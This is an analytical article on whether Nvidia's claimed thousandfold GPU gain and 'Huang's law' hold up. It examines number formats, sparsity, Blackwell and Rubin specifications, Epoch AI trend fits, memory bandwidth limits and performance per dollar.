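Tensor cores also took away much of the advantage of chips built only for neural networks. Nvidia's blog post on the keynote quotes Dally as saying GPUs can be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while staying programmable. His figures support this for instruction overhead, because a chip without instructions would save only 16% of the energy IMMA uses. Such a chip could still save energy in other ways, for example by moving data shorter distances.

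This source of improvement is nearly exhausted. In a lecture in Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Dally (2026) put the overhead on Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%. If that is a share of total energy, eliminating it would yield only about 12% more operations per joule.

### Sparsity and the doubled peak

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them hardly changes its answers. Skipping them individually is hard for a GPU because its arithmetic units work in lockstep and the near-zero weights occur at irregular positions. Dally says he spent four or five years on the problem after co-writing a 2015 paper on removing weights.

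Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, forces the zeros into a regular pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. In every group of four weights, at least two must be zero. If the weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, the chip stores 0.9 and −0.4 along with their positions. It then multiplies them by the first and fourth of the matching inputs, doing two multiplications instead of four. Dally's 2022 slides, published by ACM, give the A100's peak on 8-bit integers as 624 trillion operations per second without this feature and 1,248 trillion with it, a figure that includes the multiplications the chip skips.

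To use the feature, a developer has to set the smallest weights to zero in this pattern and then train the network further so the remaining weights can compensate. Dally and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on a wide range of networks, including vision networks. But a network gains nothing without this process, and SemiAnalysis says that no one uses 2:4 sparsity. Even if a few developers do use it, the typical gain on real workloads is zero.

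A developer who did use it would gain less than a factor of two. If matrix products take 80% of the running time, halving that time makes the program 1.67 times as fast. When the chip generates text for one user, the gain depends on how much less weight data it has to read. With 8-bit weights, a group of four shrinks from 32 bits to 20, because the chip reads only two weights and a two-bit position for each, so the speedup is at most 1.6-fold.

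The tensor-core speeds listed in the H100 datasheet by NVIDIA (2024) are half as high without sparsity, according to a footnote. Dally's thousandfold gain is therefore about 500-fold for an ordinary network without sparsity, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 years to 1.1.

### The gain per watt and per square millimetre

The most powerful H100 has 1.45 times the area of the K20X and 3 times the power rating. TechPowerUp lists the K20X at 561 square millimetres and 235 watts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* gives the H100's area as 814 square millimetres, and Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. The table gives the gain from the K20X to the H100, with the doubling time over ten years in brackets.

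| H100 arithmetic, compared with 32-bit on the K20X | Per chip | Per watt | Per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with sparsity | 1,005 times (1.0 years) | 337 times (1.2 years) | 693 times (1.1 years) |
| 8-bit without sparsity | 502 times (1.1 years) | 169 times (1.4 years) | 346 times (1.2 years) |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 17 times (2.4 years) | 5.7 times (4.0 years) | 11.7 times (2.8 years) |

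Correcting for power and area weakens the claim but doesn't overturn it. Without sparsity and at constant power, the gain is still 169-fold, five times what the weak version of Huang's law requires over a decade. Holding the number format constant makes a much bigger difference. A program that needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can run at most 17 times faster on the H100, which is less than even the weak version requires.

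The gain per watt also depends on the version of the H100. Dally's slides list the H100 at 9 trillion operations per second per watt, but the fastest model's 4,000 trillion operations per second at 700 watts works out to only 5.7 trillion per watt. The higher figure fits the H100 NVL, which performs up to 3,341 trillion operations per second on 350 to 400 watts. The NVL does 500 to 570 times as much per watt as the K20X. Chips are more efficient at lower voltages and clock speeds, and Nvidia gave up some of that efficiency in its fastest model for more speed per chip.

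Dally's four factors also multiply to the full 1,000 without counting the tripled power or the larger die. In the Singapore lecture, he said he had used performance per watt to estimate how much the manufacturing process contributed. If all four factors describe efficiency, they should multiply to about 337.

The H100's specifications suggest that the excess might be in Dally's factors for 8-bit numbers, tensor cores and sparsity. Those factors multiply to 400, but the chip's peak with all three is 59 times its ordinary 32-bit peak of 67 trillion operations per second. The rest of the thousandfold gain is a 17-fold improvement in 32-bit arithmetic, which did not come from any of the three. Higher power accounts for a factor of 3 in that improvement and, by Dally's estimate, better manufacturing for 2.5, which leaves about 2.3 for other design improvements.

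This alternative split is rough, because a chip without tensor cores would have had room for more 32-bit units. But Nvidia clearly improved its designs in ways that Dally doesn't list. The M40 was 1.7 times as fast as the K20X with the same 28-nanometre process and 32-bit format, and it used only about 6% more power.

The starting point also favours a large gain. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, and devoted part of the chip to 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. Some of the thousandfold gain therefore comes from specialising a general-purpose processor, which can only happen once.

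### Does Huang's law depend on Moore's law?

Joel Hruska objects that Huang's law can't exist without Moore's law. The Chip Letter replies that Huang's law depends on Moore's law "only in part", since Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold gain to the manufacturing process. The Chip Letter describes this as a fortieth of the improvement, but the factors multiply, so the number of doublings is a better measure. A factor of 2.5 is 1.3 doublings out of about 10, or 13%. Without the process improvement, Dally's figures would still give a 400-fold gain.

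Hruska also argued from Dally's chart, which then ended with the A100. He said that most of the improvements came with a new manufacturing process, except in the steps from the K20X to the M40 and from the V100 to the Q8000. But the largest jump on the chart, from the P100 to the V100, also owed little to better manufacturing. Nvidia moved from a process called 16 nanometres to one called 12, but Wccftech's figures show that density rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 million transistors per square millimetre. The V100 was 5.9 times as fast mainly because of its tensor cores. The three steps with little or no change in density together gave a 21-fold gain, and the other three gave a 47-fold gain.

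Hruska's objection is stronger when applied to the space tensor cores take up. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors, or 12.6 million per square millimetre, and the H100 has 80 billion, or 98 million per square millimetre, a 7.8-fold increase in density. With the K20X's manufacturing process, 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,300 square millimetres. Dally and colleagues describe the A100, at 826 square millimetres, as already at the limit of what a factory can print as one chip.

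A chip of the H100's size made in the old process would fit only about an eighth of the H100's circuits. It would also run more slowly. The M40, the last 28-nanometre chip in Dally's series, ran at 1.1 gigahertz, while the H100's tensor cores must run at about 1.8 gigahertz to reach their rated peak. With both limits, an H100 would do about 310 trillion operations per second, roughly 80 times as many as the K20X. On this estimate, better manufacturing contributed a factor of about 13, not 2.5.

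The estimates differ because they concern different limits. Dally's estimate measures how much less energy an operation uses in a newer process, and those savings have been disappointing since the end of Dennard scaling. The estimate of 13 depends on how many circuits fit on a chip and how fast they run. Dally said in his lecture that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three between 28 and 4 nanometres. Because the spacing shrank in both directions, this allows almost nine times as many circuits in the same area.

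Hruska was therefore right that much of the gain needed Moore's law. But even with no progress in manufacturing, an 80-fold gain over ten years would be a doubling every 1.6 years, or every 1.9 years without sparsity. Better design and shorter number formats could have met the weak version of Huang's law almost on their own that decade. They probably couldn't repeat that gain, because most of the instruction overhead is gone and the shortest formats have few bits left to remove.

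### Blackwell: four-bit numbers and a second die

In his 2026 lecture, Dally broke down the 5,000-fold gain over the 12 years from the K20X to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. He attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to a second die. Together these multiply to 384, which leaves a factor of 13 for complex instructions, nearly the same as before.

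Nvidia sells Blackwell's two large dies in one package as a single GPU. Dally admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting them as one, and later said that the gain was really 2,500 times. A gain of that size over 12 years means performance doubled every 1.06 years instead of every 0.98.

From the H100 to Blackwell, the quoted peak rises about fivefold, from 3,958 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. Halving the bits per number accounts for a factor of 2 and adding a second die for another factor of 2, so each die is only about 1.3 times as fast on numbers of the same length. Efficiency improved somewhat more. The ordinary B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, about 1.6 times as many per watt as the H100, although its manufacturing process is only slightly better.

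Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia needed ways to use them efficiently. The Next Platform reports that the accuracy of BERT, a language model, drops sharply if the developer simply rounds its numbers to 4-bit integers. Blackwell's format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so a group of very small weights and a group of large ones can both use the whole range of values. The scale factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number, so each NVFP4 number effectively takes 4.5 bits.

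The other technique is clipping. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Sixteen evenly spaced values over the full range are about 0.11 apart, which is too coarse for most of the weights. If the developer replaces every weight above 0.2 with 0.2 and every weight below −0.2 with −0.2, the sixteen values can be about 0.027 apart. This makes the few large weights less accurate but all the others more accurate. Dally says that with the best choice of limit, four bits are nearly as good as six.

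Blackwell Ultra, the next version, shows how the choice of format can affect the measured rate of progress. NVIDIA (2025) lists it at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, compared with about 10,000 trillion for the fastest version of the B200. The 8-bit peak stayed at 5,000 trillion. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia made room for more 4-bit units by removing many of the 64-bit ones. The new chip is therefore about 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic, no faster at 8-bit, and slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientists need.

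### Rubin: a gain without a new format

Nvidia scheduled Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for the second half of 2026. The table gives peak throughput for whole packages, in trillions of operations per second. The H100 and Blackwell figures exclude sparsity.

| Chip | Large dies | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | 8-bit peak per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1,979 | none | 1,979 |
| B200, fastest version | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
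| Blackwell Ultra | 2 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Rubin | 2 | 16,700 | 50,000 | 8,300 |

Nvidia's 2025 slides give the Rubin figures for a rack of 72 packages, which reaches 1.2 million trillion 8-bit operations per second. The later *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Conference* (jazracherif, 2026) agrees, quoting 60 exaflops for a system with 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or about 52,000 trillion operations per second per GPU.

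Rubin's peak is 3.3 times Blackwell Ultra's at both 8 and 4 bits. Both packages have two large dies and support 4-bit numbers, so a shorter format or an extra die cannot explain the increase. It must come from better manufacturing, higher power and changes to the design. Manufacturing alone is unlikely to be enough, because Dally credits all the improvements from 28 to 4 nanometres with a threefold gain in efficiency. How much of the rest comes from higher power matters to buyers because their data centres have a limited power supply.

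Rubin came four years after the H100 and is 8.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers, a doubling every 1.3 years. Per die, it is 4.2 times as fast, a doubling every 1.9 years. On the per-die measure, Nvidia has kept just within the weak version of Huang's law since 2022 without counting gains from shorter number formats, sparsity or extra dies, but its chips also use more power.

Even the number of GPUs in a system depends on how Nvidia counts the dies. In its 2025 slides, Nvidia called the Rubin rack NVL144, for the 144 large dies in its 72 packages, but in its 2026 description it calls the rack NVL72. Renaming the rack doubles the speed per "GPU" without making the rack any faster. In the 2025 slides, Nvidia also announced a later chip with four large dies and a 4-bit peak of 100,000 trillion operations per second. That is twice Rubin's peak from twice as many dies, so each die would be no faster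 than Rubin's.

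## Trends fitted to chip specifications

Nvidia calculated its thousandfold gain from seven chips that it chose, and it did not use the same number format for all of them. Outside researchers have fitted trends to dozens or thousands of chips, usually in one format, and found much slower growth. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that performance doubles every 2.3 years. That is too slow even for the weak version of Huang's law. Nvidia's and Epoch AI's results cover many of the same chips, and the choice of format explains nearly all of the difference in growth rates.

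### How researchers fit a trend

The researcher collects specification sheets and records each chip's release date and peak performance. A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log10(peak performance) = a + b × (release date in years)

The fitted values of a and b are those that bring the line closest to the points. The slope b is the growth in powers of ten per year, and the doubling time is 0.301 / b, because log10(2) is 0.301. A slope of 0.13 gives a doubling time of 2.3 years.

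Bootstrapping gives a range for the doubling time. With 45 chips, the computer draws 45 at random but allows repeats, so some chips appear several times and others not at all. It fits a new line to this sample, then repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The 90% interval spans the middle 90% of the resulting doubling times.

This interval only covers uncertainty about which chips are in the sample. It doesn't cover a mistake that affects all of them, such as measuring a format that AI developers no longer use. Bootstrapping individual chips also treats each one as independent evidence, but chips come in families. For example, Epoch AI's current data list ten versions of the V100.

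A fitted line also gives the same weight to a chip that sold a million units and one that hardly sold. The specifications give theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI puts utilisation in AI training between 20% and 70%. If utilisation fell as chips got faster, real speeds grew more slowly than the line shows. A straight line also makes a few large jumps look like steady growth.

### Two surveys of chips

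Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, tried to include every CPU and GPU that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000, and found 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. In their data, GPUs' peak performance per watt doubled every three to four years. For power, they used each chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, which only roughly indicates how much power the chip draws in use.

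Sun and colleagues named clock speed as the most important reason GPUs got faster, since it had tripled from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. But they compared it only with power and chip area, not with the number of arithmetic units. Between the K20X and the H100, the number of units rose 6.3-fold and the clock speed used to calculate peak FP32 performance rose 2.7-fold. Multiplied together, these give the 17-fold gain in peak FP32 performance. Extra units therefore account for about two thirds of the doublings and clock speed for one third. Epoch's study calls clock speed "only a minor driver", which is closer to the truth but slightly understates its contribution.

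They also found that GPUs from most manufacturing generations used between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre, and concluded that Dennard scaling had broadly held until the most recent generation. Dennard scaling predicts constant power per area, but designers can also produce it by limiting clock speeds and switching off idle circuits. This second explanation is more likely because supply voltages had largely stopped falling by then.

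Epoch's study used data on 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 on which researchers had trained notable AI models, and on 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The general set builds on Sun's data, so Epoch's survey is not independent of Sun's. The table gives the results for the 47 accelerators, some of which are missing values.

| Quantity | Doubling time, years | 90% interval | Gain in ten years |
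|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 performance | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 20 times |
| Transistors | 2.9 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 11 times |
| FP32 performance per watt | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 10 times |
| Memory capacity | 4 | 3 to 6 | 6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 | 3 to 5 | 6 times |

FP32 performance also doubled every 2.3 years on the general GPUs. The interval excludes Moore's predicted doubling time of two years, so the weak version of Huang's law fails at this fixed format. FP32 performance still grew faster than the number of transistors on these chips, which doubled every 2.9 years.

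Performance rose about 20-fold in a decade and performance per watt about 10-fold, which implies that power per chip doubled. Epoch found no clear trend in power itself, but the threefold rise from the K20X to the H100 suggests that power at least doubled in the leading chips.

Efficiency has improved faster in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also reports 40% a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. Those figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency every 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling time is growth of only 29% a year. The same overview reports that the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, which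 implies a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

### How much the rate depends on the data

Epoch has since replaced its dataset of 47 accelerators with a database that now covers over 180, including chips that developers used to train notable models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for AI, and chips that manufacturers clearly designed for AI. Many entries lack some specifications.

Estimates of the growth rate have varied considerably. When Epoch AI launched the database with just over 100 chips, it estimated that raw operations per second grew by around 20% a year. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, a rate Epoch still publishes. R&D World, summarising an annual report on AI, gives a 16-bit doubling time of 1.9 years. In its 2026 overview, Epoch estimates that "raw machine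 learning performance per chip" has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, database launch | 20% | 3.8 | 6 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 study, FP32 | 35% | 2.3 | 20 times |
| Rahman, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 | 22 times |
| R&D World, 16-bit | 44% | 1.9 | 38 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 overview | 60% | 1.5 | 110 times |

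The ten-year gains range from 6-fold to 110-fold, while the bootstrap interval in the 2023 study corresponds to only 14-fold to 27-fold. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from decisions about what to count. The 2026 overview doesn't name a number format, but its rate is so high that it probably includes the gains from shorter number formats and tensor cores. The weak version of Huang's law holds on that measure.

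Inconsistent entries in the data may also affect the fits. Epoch's published 16-bit series lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second, its speed without tensor cores, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, its speed with them. The series therefore shows a 17-fold gain in 18 months, whereas the gain with tensor cores on both chips is 2.3-fold. The 8-bit integer series understates progress instead. It ends with Blackwell Ultra at 160 trillion, compared with 5,000 trillion for an earlier Blackwell chip, because Nvidia cut back the newer chip's integer circuits. The two chips are equally fast on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

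Researchers also disagree about what counts as one chip. Sun and colleagues counted only one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card, but treated several chips inside one package as a single chip because programmers can use them as one. By their rule, the two dies of a Blackwell GPU count as one chip. Epoch's 2023 study lists the K80 as a single device of 1,122 square millimetres, well over the 858 it gives as the limit for one die.

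### From 2.3 years to one year

Ten years of doubling every 2.3 years is 4.3 doublings, or a factor of 20. This is the growth in FP32, but Nvidia's thousandfold figure starts with 32-bit numbers on the K20X and ends with 8-bit numbers on the H100. Epoch's study includes the missing step. It compares each chip's speed in shorter formats with the same chip's FP32 speed, and finds these average gains:

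| Format | Average gain over FP32 | H100's gain over FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 on tensor cores | 5 times | 7 times |
| FP16 on tensor cores | 8 times | 15 times |
| 8-bit integers on tensor cores | 13 times | 30 times |

The averages exclude chips that run no faster in the shorter format, so they apply to chips with dedicated circuits for it. At the FP32 rate of improvement, an eightfold gain takes about seven years.

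Combining the trend with the H100's gain, and then with the doubled peak that Nvidia quotes for structured sparsity, gives:

| Step | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of FP32 growth | 20 | 4.3 |
| From FP32 to 8-bit integers on the H100 | 30 | 4.9 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1,200 | 10.2 |

The strong version of Huang's law is ten doublings in ten years. The product of the rows is slightly higher than Nvidia's figure of 1,000 because the first row has 20, while the H100's FP32 peak was 17 times the K20X's. With 17 in that row, the product is almost exactly 1,000.

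Epoch AI has since updated the averages to about 6, 11 and 13 times, and now says that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than in FP32. But its table lists the H100 at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of 30. The figure of 59 matches Nvidia's peak with sparsity, so it already includes the last factor of two, for sparsity. Counting that factor again would wrongly raise the total to about 2,400.

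Epoch also estimates that new formats and tensor cores account for about half of the growth in performance since their introduction. The table supports this, since they contribute 4.9 of the 9.2 doublings before counting sparsity. Those 4.9 doublings, a 30-fold gain, come partly from shorter numbers, but also from the larger matrix instructions that Dally lists as a separate factor and from the chip area that Nvidia gave to tensor cores instead of FP32 units.

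### Which format to count

FP32 is now a poor guide to how fast a chip runs neural networks. The fastest chip in FP32 in Epoch's 2023 study was Nvidia's L40, a card for graphics and AI, at about 90 trillion operations per second. The H100 reaches 67 trillion, but it is more than five times as fast as the L40 on 16-bit tensor arithmetic. Meta's second MTIA chip, designed for the company's own AI services and released in 2024, reaches 2.8 trillion operations per second in FP32. That is slower than the K20X from 2012, although the MTIA chip is 45 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than the K20X is in FP32.

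Counting whichever format gives the highest number, by contrast, overstates a chip's speed, because it includes multiplications that the chip skips and formats that developers haven't adopted yet. According to Epoch AI, new formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles. Training also often needs more precision than inference, so a chip's peak 8-bit speed may be a poor guide to how fast it can train a model.

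A fairer measure would use the number format developers work in at each date. For training, that was generally 32-bit in 2012 and 16-bit on tensor cores in 2022. Peak performance then rose from 3.94 trillion to 989 trillion operations per second, or 250 times, doubling every 1.25 years. This comfortably meets the weak version of Huang's law but falls short of the strong one.

Epoch AI has also measured performance in bit-operations, counting one operation on 16-bit numbers as two on 8-bit numbers. By this count, Nvidia's GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, a doubling every 1.2 years. The raw number of operations rose about 1,600 times, from 9.3 trillion per second in FP32 to 15,000 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic, and dividing by eight for the shorter numbers gives 200. The adjustment removes the gain from shorter numbers but keeps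 the gains from tensor cores and the second die.

It is harder to tell whether the changes in format amount to a trend. The next table shows how much faster each chip is in its headline format than in FP32, without sparsity. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | FP32 peak | Headline peak | Headline format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 32-bit | 1 |
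| P100, 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 16-bit | 2 |
| V100, 2017 | 16 | 125 | 16-bit, tensor cores | 8 |
| A100, 2020 | 19.5 | 624 | 8-bit, tensor cores | 32 |
| H100, 2022 | 67 | 1,979 | 8-bit, tensor cores | 30 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 80 | 15,000 | 4-bit, tensor cores | 188 |

The ratio rose 16-fold in the four years between the P100 and the A100, stayed flat until the H100, and then jumped sixfold. A line through these points would describe three or four engineering decisions, most of which Nvidia can't repeat. Epoch's overview estimates that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and that at 4 bits there is "little or no room to shrink further". Even if networks could work with single-bit numbers, going from 4 bits to 1 would add only another factor of about four.

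Half of the past decade's rate of improvement came from shorter number formats, a source that is nearly used up, so that rate isn't evidence that other gains can replace them. Rubin's 3.3-fold increase over Blackwell Ultra is some evidence that they can, because it came without a new format. If they do, a defender of Huang's law could reasonably argue that every long trend in computing is a series of one-off improvements. Moore's law also depended on engineers finding a new way to shrink transistors each time the old one ran out.

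16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is probably the best guide to growth without new number formats, since all of Nvidia's data-centre generations since the V100 have supported it. Peak throughput rose from 125 trillion operations per second in June 2017 to 2,500 trillion on Blackwell Ultra in August 2025. This 20-fold increase amounts to doubling every 1.9 years, which narrowly satisfies the weak version. FP32 throughput rose only fivefold over the same period, because Nvidia used most of its new transistors for tensor cores. However, the 1.9-year figure is based on only a few designs and treats Blackwell's two dies as one chip. Per die, the doubling time is about 2.5 years.

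### The memory wall

All these figures concern arithmetic, but memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall in 1995, and Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) retell their argument in *AI and Memory Wall*. Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle, finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory. One operation in five then needs main memory, so if each fetch takes more than five cycles, main memory limits the speed and a faster processor wouldn't finish any sooner.

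Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. The doubling times are about 1.3, 3 and 4 years, respectively. Their speed series starts with the R10000, a 1990s CPU, so it includes the one-time switch from CPUs to GPUs as well as the move to shorter number formats. This helps explain why the series is much steeper than Epoch's.

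They also showed the effect on two language models of about the same size. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time, a process limited by memory speed. The two need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length on an Intel server CPU. It was even slower than BERT-Large, which needs more operations. The test used a batch size of one, the worst case for GPT-2, and large batches would have narrowed the gap.

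At Epoch's fitted rates, ten years of FP32 growth and the move to 8-bit numbers made arithmetic about 600 times faster, while memory bandwidth grew 5.7 times. Because 8-bit numbers take up a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones, a chip can read about 23 times as many numbers per second. A program limited by memory bandwidth therefore doubled in speed only every 2.2 years, even with the shorter format.

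Most programs both do arithmetic and move data to and from memory. Suppose that arithmetic took 95% of a program's time on the old chip and memory traffic 5%, with no overlap. The new chip does arithmetic 600 times faster and moves data 23 times faster, so the program takes 0.95/600 + 0.05/23, or 0.0038, of its former time. It runs about 270 times faster, and memory traffic now takes 58% of the time. Making the arithmetic another ten times faster would speed up the program by a factor of only about 1.6.

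The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth hasn't widened steadily, and bandwidth on the most recent data-centre chips has grown faster than Epoch's four-year doubling. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the growth from the A100 to the B200 at about seven times for 16-bit arithmetic and four times for memory bandwidth. The two chips are about four years apart, so bandwidth doubled about every two years. The gap widened only between the A100 and the H100, since the B200's break-even point, in operations per byte, is slightly lower than the H100's.

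The large chips in this comparison use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Many of the graphics cards in Epoch's sample use cheaper memory on the circuit board, which may partly explain the slower fitted rate. Some companies avoid slower off-chip memory by keeping all the data on the processor itself. Groq's chip reads its on-chip memory at about 80 terabytes per second, ten times the B200's rate, but holds only hundreds of megabytes. A model with 60 gigabytes of weights would need more than a hundred Groq chips.

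Developers can also add bandwidth by buying more GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, mostly because companies bought more chips. But chips that share a model have to exchange data over slower links. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and communicates with neighbouring GPUs at 900. The standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a server, PCI Express, improved only from 32 to 128 gigabytes per second between 2011 and 2023, doubling every six years.

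Because of these limits, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that combines arithmetic with memory and communication between chips. Li uses it to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Rising chip sales increase both totals, so they can't explain the difference. The newer chips must have improved more in memory and communication than in 8-bit arithmetic, the reverse of what the memory wall would predict. For this kind of work, a trend in peak operations per second would have understated recent progress.

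## What prices and sales show

A developer with a fixed budget cares less about the speed of one chip than about how much speed each dollar buys:

computing power bought = budget × (performance per chip ÷ price per chip)

In late 2025, an H100 cost $26,000 and a GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, cost roughly $42,000, according to Epoch AI's data. The GB300 has 3.8 times the peak performance of an H100, counted in bit-operations, but only 2.3 times as much per dollar.

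Rising prices therefore slow the growth in performance per dollar. If T is the doubling time of each quantity, then

1 / T(performance per dollar) = 1 / T(performance) − 1 / T(price)

If performance doubles every year and prices double every three years, performance per dollar doubles every 1.5 years. If prices also doubled every year, the strong version of Huang's law would still hold, but a fixed budget would buy no more computing power than before.

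The performance of a single chip still has some strategic importance when buyers can link many chips into a cluster, though the think tank IFP argues that it has little. A job on fewer chips usually loses less time exchanging data, and every chip needs a share of a server, a network and a building. If that share added $20,000 to the cost of each chip, the GB300's advantage per dollar would rise from 2.3 times to 2.8 times. The real increase is smaller because the GB300 needs more power and a more expensive server.

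### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets and obtained prices for 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia had released since 2006, including many gaming cards. Their FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier studies of GPUs had estimated doubling times of 1.5 to 4.4 years.

| GPUs in the sample | Number | Doubling time of performance, years | Doubling time of performance per dollar, years |
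|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| Used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Best in each month | 57 | 2.69 | 2.95 |

Prices made little difference in this period. The first row and the formula above imply that the price of a GPU rose by less than 2% a year.

The GPUs that machine-learning researchers used improved somewhat faster than the rest, though the difference from the full sample was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspects that part of the faster improvement reflects a change in buying habits, because the older chips in that group offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available.

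Epoch AI also compared its results with the rate in Huang's 2018 keynote, a doubling every 1.08 years, and called that rate "strongly overstated". The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huang, because his figure came from timed simulations, whereas the study used peak FP32 speeds, which exclude tensor cores. But it does show that ordinary arithmetic became cheaper much more slowly than Huang's rate would suggest.

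### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI weighted chips by their sales instead of counting every model equally. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × number sold)

where Σ means adding up the results for all 24 chips. Performance is in peak bit-operations per second (operations times bits per number), and prices are in 2025 dollars.

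Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years). This estimate falls well short of the strong version of Huang's law. It meets the weak version, which requires doubling within two years, although the interval extends past that limit.

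The growth was very uneven. The next table, calculated from the study's quarterly data, shows performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending on chips, billions of dollars | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
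| Second quarter of 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. Most of the money went to the H100, whose speed didn't change, so buyers gained mainly because its price fell gradually, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. When Blackwell chips arrived, performance per dollar began to double roughly every year.

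American export rules also lowered the average. To comply with them, Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of the H100 for China that offered only about a third as much performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending from the spring of 2024 to early 2025. Without it, the average for the second quarter of 2024 would have been 1.05 instead of 0.98.

The 49% rate depends a good deal on how one fits the trend line, because the data cover only one change of generation. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, or a doubling in just over two years, which is slightly too slow to meet the weak version. Growth slowed again to between 2% and 3% in the final quarter of 2025, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

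### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation. It has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Over the roughly nine years between the two chips, performance doubled every 1.2 years and price doubled about every 3.7 years, so performance per dollar doubled only every 1.7 years. The higher prices offset nearly a third of the doublings in performance.

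The gain per dollar also depends heavily on the number format. This table uses the same two chips and the same prices throughout:

| What is counted | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 operations | 8.6 times | 1.6 times | 14 years |
| 16-bit operations | 134 times | 24 times | 2.0 years |
| Bit-operations in the best format | 200 times | 37 times | 1.7 years |
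| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 800 times | 145 times | 1.3 years |

Performance per dollar improved very little over nine years for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though few people would buy a GB300 for that. It doubled about every two years for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training.

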